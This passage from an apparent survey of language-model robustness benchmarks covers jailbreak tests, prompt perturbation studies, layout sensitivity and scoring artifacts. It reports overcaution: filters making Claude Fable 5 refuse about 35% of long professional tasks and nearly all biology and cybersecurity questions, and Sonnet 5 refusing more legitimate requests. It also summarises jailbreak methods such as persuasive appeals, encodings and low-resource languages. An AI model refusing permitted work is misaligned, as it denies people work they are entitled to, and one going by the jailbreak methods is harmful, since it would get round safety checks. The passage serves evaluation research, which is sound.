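| Llama-3-70B | 35% | −1 | +1 | +9 | +10 | +8 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | −1 | +12 | −4 | +17 | +8 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | −13 | +2 | −11 | +16 | +7 |

Prompt robustness and adversarial robustness overlap here. The same misspelt request is a test of prompt robustness if the user typed carelessly, and a jailbreak if they misspelt it on purpose to avoid a refusal. Technical vocabulary raised the fulfilment rate of all eight models, and someone who knows the subject might use it without meaning to get around a refusal. Persuasive appeals are more clearly adversarial and had much larger effects. They raised GPT-4o's rate from 30% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the type of appeal.

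Encoding the requests instead lowered most models' fulfilment rates. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 67% to 2% or less because it could not understand the requests and produced nonsense, which counts as refusal. GPT-4o complied more often than usual with two of the four encodings, possibly because it could read them. A more capable model can therefore look less safe on such a test because it understands more of the prompts. The pattern was similar in languages with less training data. In Tamil, Mistral-7B fulfilled far fewer requests than in English, while the more multilingual Llama-3 and Gemma models fulfilled far more.

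A lower fulfilment rate is not always better. The 44 categories include legal advice, which most of the models gave and Gemini-1.5-Flash always refused. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics, in line with OpenAI's published policy. GPT-4o's 30% fulfilment rate partly reflects what OpenAI allows, so the changes in the rate when requests are reworded are more informative about robustness than the original rate.

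### Current models

Developers now run similar tests before release and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes static jailbreak tests and tests in which an adaptive automated attacker holds a conversation with the model. If the attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is the same idea as pass^k. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models on both kinds of test.

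*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Some of that difference may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. The same selection effect made BERT do worse than guessing on AdvGLUE. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

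Tests from outside the companies also show improvement, but they have found no model that is immune. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. It also reports that jailbreaking one model for certain kinds of malicious request took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about jailbreaks that work across many requests, appears to give the same result as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and adds that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance. Effort is a sensible measure here because, if experts eventually succeed against every system, the attack success rate is 100% for all of them and cannot show which is harder to break.

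*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger automated test, in which the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attack counts as successful only if at least four of five LLM judges agree. The June 2026 version, which covered only Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used a majority of three judges. It found that both models resisted most attacks but gave more harmful answers than the overall averages suggested.

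The stricter rule could greatly reduce false positives. If each judge had Llama-3-70B's false positive rate of 11.6% and erred independently, a majority of three would wrongly flag 3.7% of harmless responses, while four out of five would flag fewer than 0.1%. But language models tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

The score also depends on which safeguards are switched on. OpenAI tested Astra without the filters it uses in its products, so its figures describe the model alone, and a customer's attempt would also have to get past the filters. Filters can also block legitimate work. When Anthropic's filters stop a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and that the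 testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, show no switch to Opus 4.8 in more than 95% of sessions. Both can be true because most users rarely ask about biology or cybersecurity, but the overall figure doesn't show how often the filters stop people who do.

Models that refuse harmful requests more reliably do not always refuse more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. On tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

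## PromptRobust and Brittlebench: misspelt and reworded prompts

Most people who misspell a prompt are typing quickly, not trying to get around a refusal. PromptRobust (2023) and Brittlebench (2026) test how models handle such slips by making small changes to prompts for ordinary tasks. They choose the changes differently, so their scores measure different things.

### How PromptRobust alters an instruction

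AdvGLUE changes the text a model has to classify. *PromptRobust* (2023) instead changes the instruction before the text, such as a request to label a review as positive or negative. One instruction often serves thousands of inputs, so a single bad edit can spoil the answers to all of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues first released the benchmark as *PromptBench* (2023).

PromptRobust covers 13 datasets, whose tasks include judging sentiment, translation and mathematics. For each of 57 combinations of model and dataset, Zhu and colleagues took 12 instructions that worked well and altered each in seven ways. This gave 84 altered prompts per combination and 4,788 in total.

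| Level | What changes | Average performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Typing errors, made by TextBugger or DeepWordBug | 21% and 17% |
| Words | Similar words, chosen by TextFooler or BERT-ATTACK | 31% and 33% |
| Sentences | A random string of letters and digits, or a phrase such as "and true is true", added at the end | 12% and 11% |
| Meaning | The whole instruction, written in another language and translated into English | 22% |

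The name of the last level is confusing, because the translated instructions are supposed to keep the same meaning.

The performance drop rate is the share of the clean score that a model loses:

performance drop rate = 1 − (perturbed score ÷ clean score)

The performance drop rate is one minus the retention ratio. If a misspelt instruction lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the rate is 1 − 60/80, or 25%, although the drop is 20 percentage points. The rate is negative if the altered instruction works better than the original.

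The paper's introduction gives an average loss of 39% for word-level edits, as *PromptBench* did, but the results support only 31% to 33%. The averages also combine very different models. Vicuna lost 69% of its clean score on average and Llama 2 lost 51%, but ChatGPT lost 18%, and Google's T5-large and UL2 lost 13% and 8%. Including three worked examples in the prompt reduced the average loss from about a third to 21%.

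The choice of which instructions to alter probably makes these losses look larger. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions of each type and altered only the three that scored best. Some of those will have suited the model unusually well, so almost any rewording would have scored somewhat lower, even if it was just as clear.

### Why the same benchmark has two labels

Zhu and colleagues call the altered instructions "adversarial prompts", though they admit this slightly misuses the term. They aimed to imitate users' mistakes, and at least 85% of the participants in their human study found the altered prompts acceptable. Ni and colleagues therefore list the benchmark under prompt robustness. Both labels are defensible, because the edits resemble an ordinary user's, but a program chose many of them as an attacker would.

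For the character and word levels, the program searches for the edit that does the most damage. In symbols, it looks for the change δ, among those it is allowed to make, that maximises

Σ L(f(P + δ, x), y)

Here P is the instruction, x is an input with correct answer y, f is the model, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The sum is over all inputs. Producing one altered prompt took about 100 passes through the data on average.

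As with repeated jailbreak attempts, trying many edits to a prompt and keeping the one that lowers performance most can expose a weakness that a single random typo would rarely trigger. The performance drop rate for edits chosen this way is therefore closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would experience.

The transfer results suggest that the search found weaknesses specific to particular models. Vicuna lost 69% of its score on average to edits made against it, but word swaps that BERT-ATTACK found against ChatGPT lowered its score by only 8%, and those found against T5-large raised it. If the edits had simply made the instructions unclear, they should have hurt Vicuna's score whichever model they were made for. GPT-4's average loss of 8% is therefore weak evidence of its robustness, because searching against GPT-4 was too expensive and Zhu and colleagues tested it only on prompts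 made for ChatGPT.

### Brittlebench: edits chosen without looking at the answers

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies edits without first checking how the model responds to them. It alters questions from eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval, which tests programming, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

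They used four groups of edits:

- word-level edits, such as typing errors, missing function words, split or merged words and extra spaces
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

The table shows the drop from the most damaging edit in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

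| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

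The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported losses of up to about 12%. The October revision raised this to about 21%, which matches the effect of padding on Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest result in the table. Few users put five quotation marks around a question, so the 21% figure is a poor guide to everyday use. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points to padding.

The word-level edits are closer to what users do, but the typing errors were much more frequent than normal, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected for one by default. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2% on MMLU from typing errors, which seems quite good given how many there were. GPT-5 did worse on word-level edits, although Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and expect it would do better with more.

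Paraphrasing had almost no effect on any model except GPT-5. The effect may have been small partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that language models tend to standardise wording, which could make a question easier. Paraphrases written by people might hurt performance more.

Combining edits also increases the damage. Some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the order of the edits mattered. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly steadier. In a test with three of the word-level edits, its average drop fell from 2.79 points to 2.38.

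### Whether the altered questions still have the same answer

Many of AdvGLUE's generated examples had wrong labels, and Brittlebench could have the same problem. Romanou and colleagues had three experts and an LLM judge review the four riskiest kinds of edit. The LLM judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed to answer them. In one type of failure, an edit broke up the phrase "greater than" and changed the question's logic.

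Tran (2026), in *perturber*, found a lower rate with a different test. IBM's perturber tool makes 68 kinds of edit, one at a time, so that separate studies can apply exactly the same change. Tran used an LLM judge to compare the text before and after each edit, and it rated the meaning as unchanged for 74% of word-level edits. The two results are compatible, since a question can lose some of its meaning and still have the same correct answer. Romanou and colleagues' test is more relevant for a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong.

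### What the figures on ranking and variance mean

Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the order of all six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), although Tran describes it as a reversal between two models. Six models form 15 pairs. If each pair had an independent 6.4% chance of swapping places, at least one pair would swap about 63% of the time. The pairs are not independent, but the calculation shows that most pairs could keep their order after an edit even though the full ranking often changes. Models with nearly equal scores will swap places most easily.

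The effect on the rankings also depended on the type of edit. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the rankings most when the prompt contained no worked examples, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 between the rankings before and after the edit. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation changed them less, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91.

Romanou and colleagues also find that phrasing accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They record whether the model answers each question correctly under each version of the prompt, then divide the variance into two parts. One comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model getting the same question right under some versions and wrong under others.

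Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four versions. It gets two questions right in every version, one wrong in every version, and the last one right in two of the four versions. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. The variance for a single question is p(1 − p), where p is the share of versions answered correctly. This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the last question and zero for the others, so the average over the four questions is 0.0625. Phrasing therefore accounts for 0.0625/0.234, or 27%, of the total variance.

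In Brittlebench, the share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. The share needs to be read alongside accuracy, because even a reliable model can have a high share. If a model always gets 95 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other five right half the time, its accuracy is 97.5%, but phrasing accounts for 51% of the variance. A model that made a fresh guess every time would have a share close to 100%.

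It is also an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and some answers may have changed because of randomness in the model's output rather than the edit.

Average accuracy can hide these changes altogether. In an example from Tran, an edit that swaps easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers. Each model's accuracy barely changed, because the edit corrected roughly as many answers as it made wrong.

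### Whether larger models are steadier

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters by introducing typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. They found no clear link between model size and robustness. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had the largest loss on a set of long reasoning problems, at 9.79% with typing errors, while some much smaller models improved slightly. On MMLU, the smaller Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, at 10.6%. Kodavali and Singh suggest that both Phi models were vulnerable because their training relied heavily on synthetic text, which may contain few mistakes.

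The improvements are hard to interpret because chance can easily raise the score of a small model that is mostly guessing. Kodavali and Singh also replaced the correct option with "None of these", and models did much worse on most of the benchmarks. That edit changes the correct answer and may make the question harder, so the result does not show sensitivity to wording.

Unlike LANTERN, Brittlebench included models above 14 billion parameters. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the largest models lost about 2 points less to word-level edits than the smallest. Size helped less consistently with padding, where Qwen3-8B did much worse than Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 lost about as much to word-level edits as Qwen3-4B, although it started from a higher clean score.

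Zhu and colleagues likewise found that larger versions of Llama 2 were usually more robust. Together, the studies suggest that a larger model from the same family will probably be slightly more robust, but that size is a poor predictor of which of two unrelated models will handle mistakes in prompts better.

### Which part of a prompt matters most

Prompts for real applications often contain many sentences, some more important than others. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced PromptAnatomy, which uses a language model to sort a prompt's sentences into five parts: the role the model should play, the main instruction, additional information, the output format and examples. They then edited one part at a time by adding special characters, replacing or deleting words, rewriting sentences or deleting the whole part. They tested five models,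 including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on medical questions, translation, password strength and programming.

The main instruction mattered most. Small edits to it had an average attack success rate of about 60%, compared with 55% for control edits that avoided the meaningful parts. Deleting the instruction raised the rate to 85%, compared with 61% for the control, which is unsurprising because a model without an instruction has to guess the task.

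For the medical and password tasks, Zheng and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the output lacks the correct answer, even if the model would have got the question wrong anyway. Because the success rate is high in the control group too, the useful measure is the difference from the control, which is about 6 points for small edits to the instruction. Edits to the role, output format and examples did slightly less damage than the control edits, and edits to the additional information did about 1 point more.

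Zheng and colleagues also conclude that changes to meaning do more harm than changes to form, but the averages for the main instruction do not support this. Special characters succeeded 60.4% of the time, synonyms 59.7% and rewritten sentences 59.9%. The paper's higher headline rates come from a filter meant to keep the prompts plausible, but it keeps the 20% of prompts that a reference model scores as most unusual compared with the original, which favours badly damaged text.

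### Training the sensitivity away

Developers can reduce sensitivity without changing the model, for example by searching for a prompt that works well or by asking the same question in several ways and combining the answers. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, points out that developers must repeat these methods for each new task or question, and that the sensitivity returns when they stop. Training the model could in principle remove the sensitivity permanently.

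The simplest approach is to train on several phrasings of each task. PPCL adds a penalty when the model's answer probabilities differ between phrasings of the same question, and CoIN adds one that pushes the model's internal representations of those phrasings closer together. Sadrieh compared all three approaches with a new one that changes how training combines the phrasings.

During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter of the model. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters in one Llama model, at least two phrasings of the same examples called for adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages them, so they partly cancel out. A method called Prompt-TIES deals with the conflict in three steps:

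1. For each phrasing, discard the smallest 20% of the adjustments.
2. For each parameter, choose the direction with the larger total adjustment.
3. Average only the adjustments that go in that direction.

If the adjustments for three phrasings are +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.3, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, randomly discards adjustments in the first step.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with phrasings written by people. On the two small models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the new methods nearly halved how much results varied between phrasings of the same question. Accuracy fell somewhat on the Llama model but not on the Qwen model.

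The methods lost this advantage on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and suspects that the merging steps work poorly with LoRA. Because model size and training technique changed together, the experiment cannot show which caused the loss. PPCL gave the best results on the larger Llama model but did worse than training on a single phrasing on both Qwen models. Mixing the phrasings at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not make them noticeably more consistent.

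None of the methods removed the gap between the best and worst phrasing, which was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. The new methods had little effect on this gap because they mainly address a different problem, which is that some phrasings work well for some questions and badly for others. On average, this accounted for 54% of the variation on individual questions, but it doesn't show up in a comparison of overall scores.

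Greater consistency also does not guarantee better answers. Sadrieh examined six questions that one of the small models had answered especially inconsistently. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every phrasing for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The size of the remaining gap depends on how the tester scores the answers. When the models only had to rank a given set of answers, the gap between the best and worst phrasing shrank on all four. Sadrieh prefers to score answers that the models write themselves, because that is how people use the models, and a change of phrasing can alter the form of an answer even when the model still ranks the correct option highest.

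## FormatSpread: the same question in different layouts

A prompt can change without any change to its words. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, which leaves out typing errors and paraphrases and varies only a prompt's layout. It changes the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and labels on answer options. For example, these three prompts are equivalent under its rules:

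```
Question: Which planet is larger?
Option (A): Mars
Option (B): Jupiter
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION:: Which planet is larger? || OPTION [I]:: Mars || OPTION [II]:: Jupiter || ANSWER::
```

```
question - Which planet is larger?
option 1) - Mars
option 2) - Jupiter
answer -
```

The correct answer is B, II or 2, depending on the layout, and a person would find all three versions about equally easy.

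### How the search works

FormatSpread builds layouts with a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining parts. Each field of a prompt consists of a label such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and the text. Other rules join the fields and number the answer options. Two layouts are equivalent if they follow the same rules and use the same labels, ignoring capitalization.

Some restrictions keep the layouts natural. For instance, if all the fields share one line, a line break can't follow a label. When the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction and the worked examples change too, so they never refer to a label that isn't among the options.

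Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread reduces this with a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each layout, keep a range of plausible accuracies based on the results so far.
2. Draw a random value from each range and choose the layout with the highest value.
3. Ask the model a small batch of new questions in that layout, then update its range.
4. When half the budget is gone, use the other half to search for the worst layout in the same way.

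The search runs most of its tests on promising layouts, but it may occasionally select a layout with few results because that layout still has a wide range. With a budget of 51,200 answers, this search came within 1 point of the true spread between the best and worst layouts, while dividing the budget equally among the layouts came within 4 points.

Improving a layout one small change at a time would not have worked well. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in only about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

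### What the median and the maximum mean

Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Their best-known result is a difference of up to 76 points between layouts for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. They also ran a larger search on two other models, with 320 layouts and up to 40,000 answers per task. The table shows the resulting spreads in percentage points.

| Model | Median task | Mean | Top quarter of tasks | Maximum |
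|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 14.8 or more | 56.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17.1 | 22.1 | 29.2 or more | 87.6 |

The gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst layouts had a median of 6.4 points across tasks, but was as much as 56.2 points on one task. The median is a better guide to how much layout matters on an ordinary task, while the maximum is a reason to test more than one layout when the task is important.

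The maximum is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts that the search found for the most sensitive of 53 tasks. The median is also a gap between best and worst layouts, so two layouts chosen at random would usually be closer together. In a separate test of 500 layouts, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 4 points on the median task.

Layout also affected comparisons between models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in another. Using the same layout for every model does not make the comparison fair, because no layout was good for all of them. A layout that was worse than another for one model was also worse for a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance.

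These models are now several generations old. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (the last three are common ways to mark up structured text). No format was best overall, and the more capable models were less sensitive to the choice but still affected by it.

### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change. Many benchmarks put a few worked examples before the question, and the team changed only the character between those examples. They tried 30 characters, including a line break, a comma and a question mark. The table shows the spread in percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

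| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

Choosing the right character could put any of the open models compared in first place on MMLU. The larger Llama model was no steadier overall than the smaller one.

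GPT-4o's extremes are also misleading. It scored 78.6% with an at sign and 33.0% with a question mark, but 28 of the 30 characters gave scores between 61% and 79%. Without the question mark and the colon, the spread would have been about 18 points rather than 46.

Su and colleagues recommend telling the model which character separates the examples. This raised average scores, such as from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, but had much less effect on the spread. On the same benchmark, Qwen's spread fell to 15.7 points, but the smaller Llama's only fell from 18.3 to 17.5, and the larger Llama's rose slightly. The choice of character therefore still matters even when the prompt specifies it.

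They also trained a small Llama model with varied separators and report no consistent improvement. But after ordinary training on the same data, the model's MMLU scores varied by only 1.2 points between separators, so there was little sensitivity to remove.

### Are the models at fault, or the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. It criticises two common methods. Answer matching looks for expected text in the response. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and ignores what it would write. A model that would begin its correct answer with "I have chosen option B" may still give a low probability to "B" alone.

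Suppose the correct answer to a question about a story is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". One common matching rule, called F1, measures the overlap in words:

- One of the model's two words is in the expected answer, so precision is 1/2.
- One of the expected answer's two words is in the response, so recall is also 1/2.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.5.

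If a change of layout leads the model to write "Fifty years" instead of "50 years", its score falls from 1 to 0.5, although both answers are right. Exact-match scoring would give "Fifty years" zero.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in wording as well as layout. An LLM judge, given the question, decided whether the model's response matched the correct answer.

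The largest change was for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of models also became more stable. This table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order.

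| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 with the judge, but that includes three commercial models that the usual method could not score. These stronger models probably make the ranking easier to reproduce. On the four open models alone, the correlation is 0.50, so the rankings still differ considerably between templates.

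MATH was already stable because its scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. An ordinary program can therefore work as well as a judge if it accepts correct answers in different forms.

### Which results the argument explains

The argument applies to FormatSpread. Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by checking whether its response began with the expected answer, but most of their other results use the probabilities that models assigned to the options. When they applied this text matching to the other models, the median spread rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model. They suggest that part of the increase came from responses that contained no valid option.

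Which layout gives better accuracy can depend on how answers are scored. In one of the paper's examples, a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when scoring was done by comparing probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when scoring was done by matching text.

Su and colleagues used the same kinds of scoring, with probabilities for the open models and text matching for GPT-4o. Their original matching rule parsed GPT-4o's responses incorrectly, so they wrote another that accepts a letter at the start of a response or after a phrase such as "the answer is". The new rule could still miss a correct answer in another form.

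Their scores also look too low. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.2% on ARC-Challenge in their tests, but 82.6% in Hua and colleagues' tests. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 60.9% and 90.3%. The prompts differed as well as the scoring, so we can't attribute the whole gap to scoring. But a test that underestimates a model's ability this much is weak evidence about how fragile the model is.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often a scoring program could read models' answers. Four models answered questions from seven benchmarks in five answer formats. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and format, accuracy and the share of readable answers had a correlation of 0.825. In the most extreme case, Phi-4 was asked for plain JSON with no Markdown but began 85.3% of its responses with a Markdown code fence. The program could read only 2.8% of the responses, and measured accuracy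 was 0.7%. Qwen-2.5-72B nearly always gave readable answers, and its average spread was 2.4 points.

Phi-4's score is almost useless as a measure of its knowledge, so in a test of knowledge the problem is a scoring error. But Phi-4 also broke an explicit instruction, and a company whose software expected plain JSON would have had a failure on nearly every request. The problem is therefore a legitimate failure in a test of instruction-following or of a working product.

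The argument is weaker for individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. Answers were either correct under all 12 templates or incorrect under all 12 for 88% of the SimpleQA questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. Over all six benchmarks, correctness changed at least once for 27% of questions. The models always chose their most likely next word, so randomness in the output does not explain these changes. Hua and colleagues present the figures as evidence of stability, which is fair for average scores, but the figures are not very reassuring for someone who asks one hard question once.

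### Whether the judge is reliable

The human check is much better evidence of the judge's accuracy than low variation is, because a judge that marked every answer correct would make every model look perfectly steady. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the majority of three annotators was 0.92 overall. It was lowest, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, where answers are short free text and a judge has the most room for interpretation. The annotators also agreed less with one another on that benchmark.

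The choice of judge made little difference for most models on ARC-Challenge. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items with two equivalent instructions. They also repeated each instruction unchanged, to find out how often a judge disagreed with itself anyway. After they subtracted that disagreement, rewording reduced agreement by these amounts on average:

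| Judge's task | Loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

These results do not refute Hua and colleagues. Comparing a response with a known correct answer is easier than deciding from memory whether a statement is true, and much easier than rating coherence. Hua and colleagues also used the same judging instruction for all the templates within a benchmark, so a different instruction might have raised or lowered all the scores together without changing the spread. *JudgeSense* varies the judge's instruction, not the form of the answer, so it does not test the more relevant question of whether a judge treats "Fifty years" and "50 years" alike.

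The problem is more serious for judgements without a reference answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which studies judges of tool use, found that changing the format of the judge's prompt shifted the results by more than 5 points for one pair of judge and model. The size of the effect varied between pairs, and on hard requests so did its direction, so there is no standard correction.

### Tasks that need no text matching

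The scoring objection is much weaker when a computer checks what the model did rather than how it phrased an answer. In the airline example, the computer checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. If a new layout makes the agent cancel the wrong flight, reading its messages more leniently will not change the result, and the same is true of a program that fails its tests. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites several studies in which small changes to a coding prompt led models to write incorrect programs, although most of those changes affected wording rather than layout alone.

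Scoring can still mark a correct answer as wrong. *τ-bench* also checks the figures in the agent's messages, and a strict check for "$50" could reject "fifty dollars". A programming test can fail because the scoring software copied the wrong part of the response. Testers can find such errors by reading a sample of the failures. But when an agent sends a booking function a date in a format the function cannot read, the agent has failed, because formatting the date correctly is part of the task.

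### Reporting results over many prompts

Better scoring removes some of the variation, and the practical way to deal with the rest is to test many prompts and report the distribution of scores. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested this approach on 20 models and 39 tasks, collecting about 6.5 million answers. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the alternative instructions and people removed the bad ones, which left an average of 175 to 240 per task on two of the three benchmarks.

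They argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. A company that puts one fixed prompt in its product can choose the best one, so it should compare models by their highest score. It should then test the chosen prompt on new questions, since the winner among 200 prompts will have been partly lucky. A developer describing a new model should report the average. For a chatbot that has to cope with many kinds of request, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score:

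combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

The second factor penalises a model whose average is far below its best. On a task about rhyming words, two models tied for the best score but did badly with most prompts. The third row shows an invented model for comparison.

| Model | Best prompt | Average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Instruct-7B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
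| Invented model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

With one carefully chosen prompt, Falcon would beat the invented model. With prompts that users write themselves, the invented model would be far better.

A single number can still leave out a lot, so it makes sense to publish the lowest, median and highest scores too. Mehta recommends adding the share of answers that the scoring program could read. That figure would have been useful in Mizrahi and colleagues' study, which required exact text matches on the BIG-bench tasks, because some of the very low scores may have come from correct answers in an unexpected form. Averaging over more prompts does not correct such errors.

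A model's average score across prompts can be estimated without testing every prompt on every question. For OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen prompt and scored the whole set, which takes about as many model calls as an ordinary test with a single prompt. They repeated this 20 times to get a steadier estimate, which still takes far fewer calls than running about 200 prompts on every question. Finding the best and worst prompts requires a more targeted search, such as FormatSpread's.

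## IFEval and IFEval++: following checkable instructions

When Phi-4 put its JSON inside a Markdown code fence, it broke an instruction that a short program can check. Every request in IFEval includes instructions of this kind. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark because human graders are slow and expensive and LLM judges can be wrong. A program can reliably check a story's word count, but not whether its tone is funny.

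IFEval's 541 prompts draw on 25 types of requirement. These requirements include a minimum or maximum number of words, a keyword that must appear a certain number of times, a response without commas, a title in double angle brackets and an answer entirely in capital letters. Zhou and colleagues added one to three random requirements to each basic request, such as "write an essay". They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and edited the results by hand.

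### Four scores from the same answers

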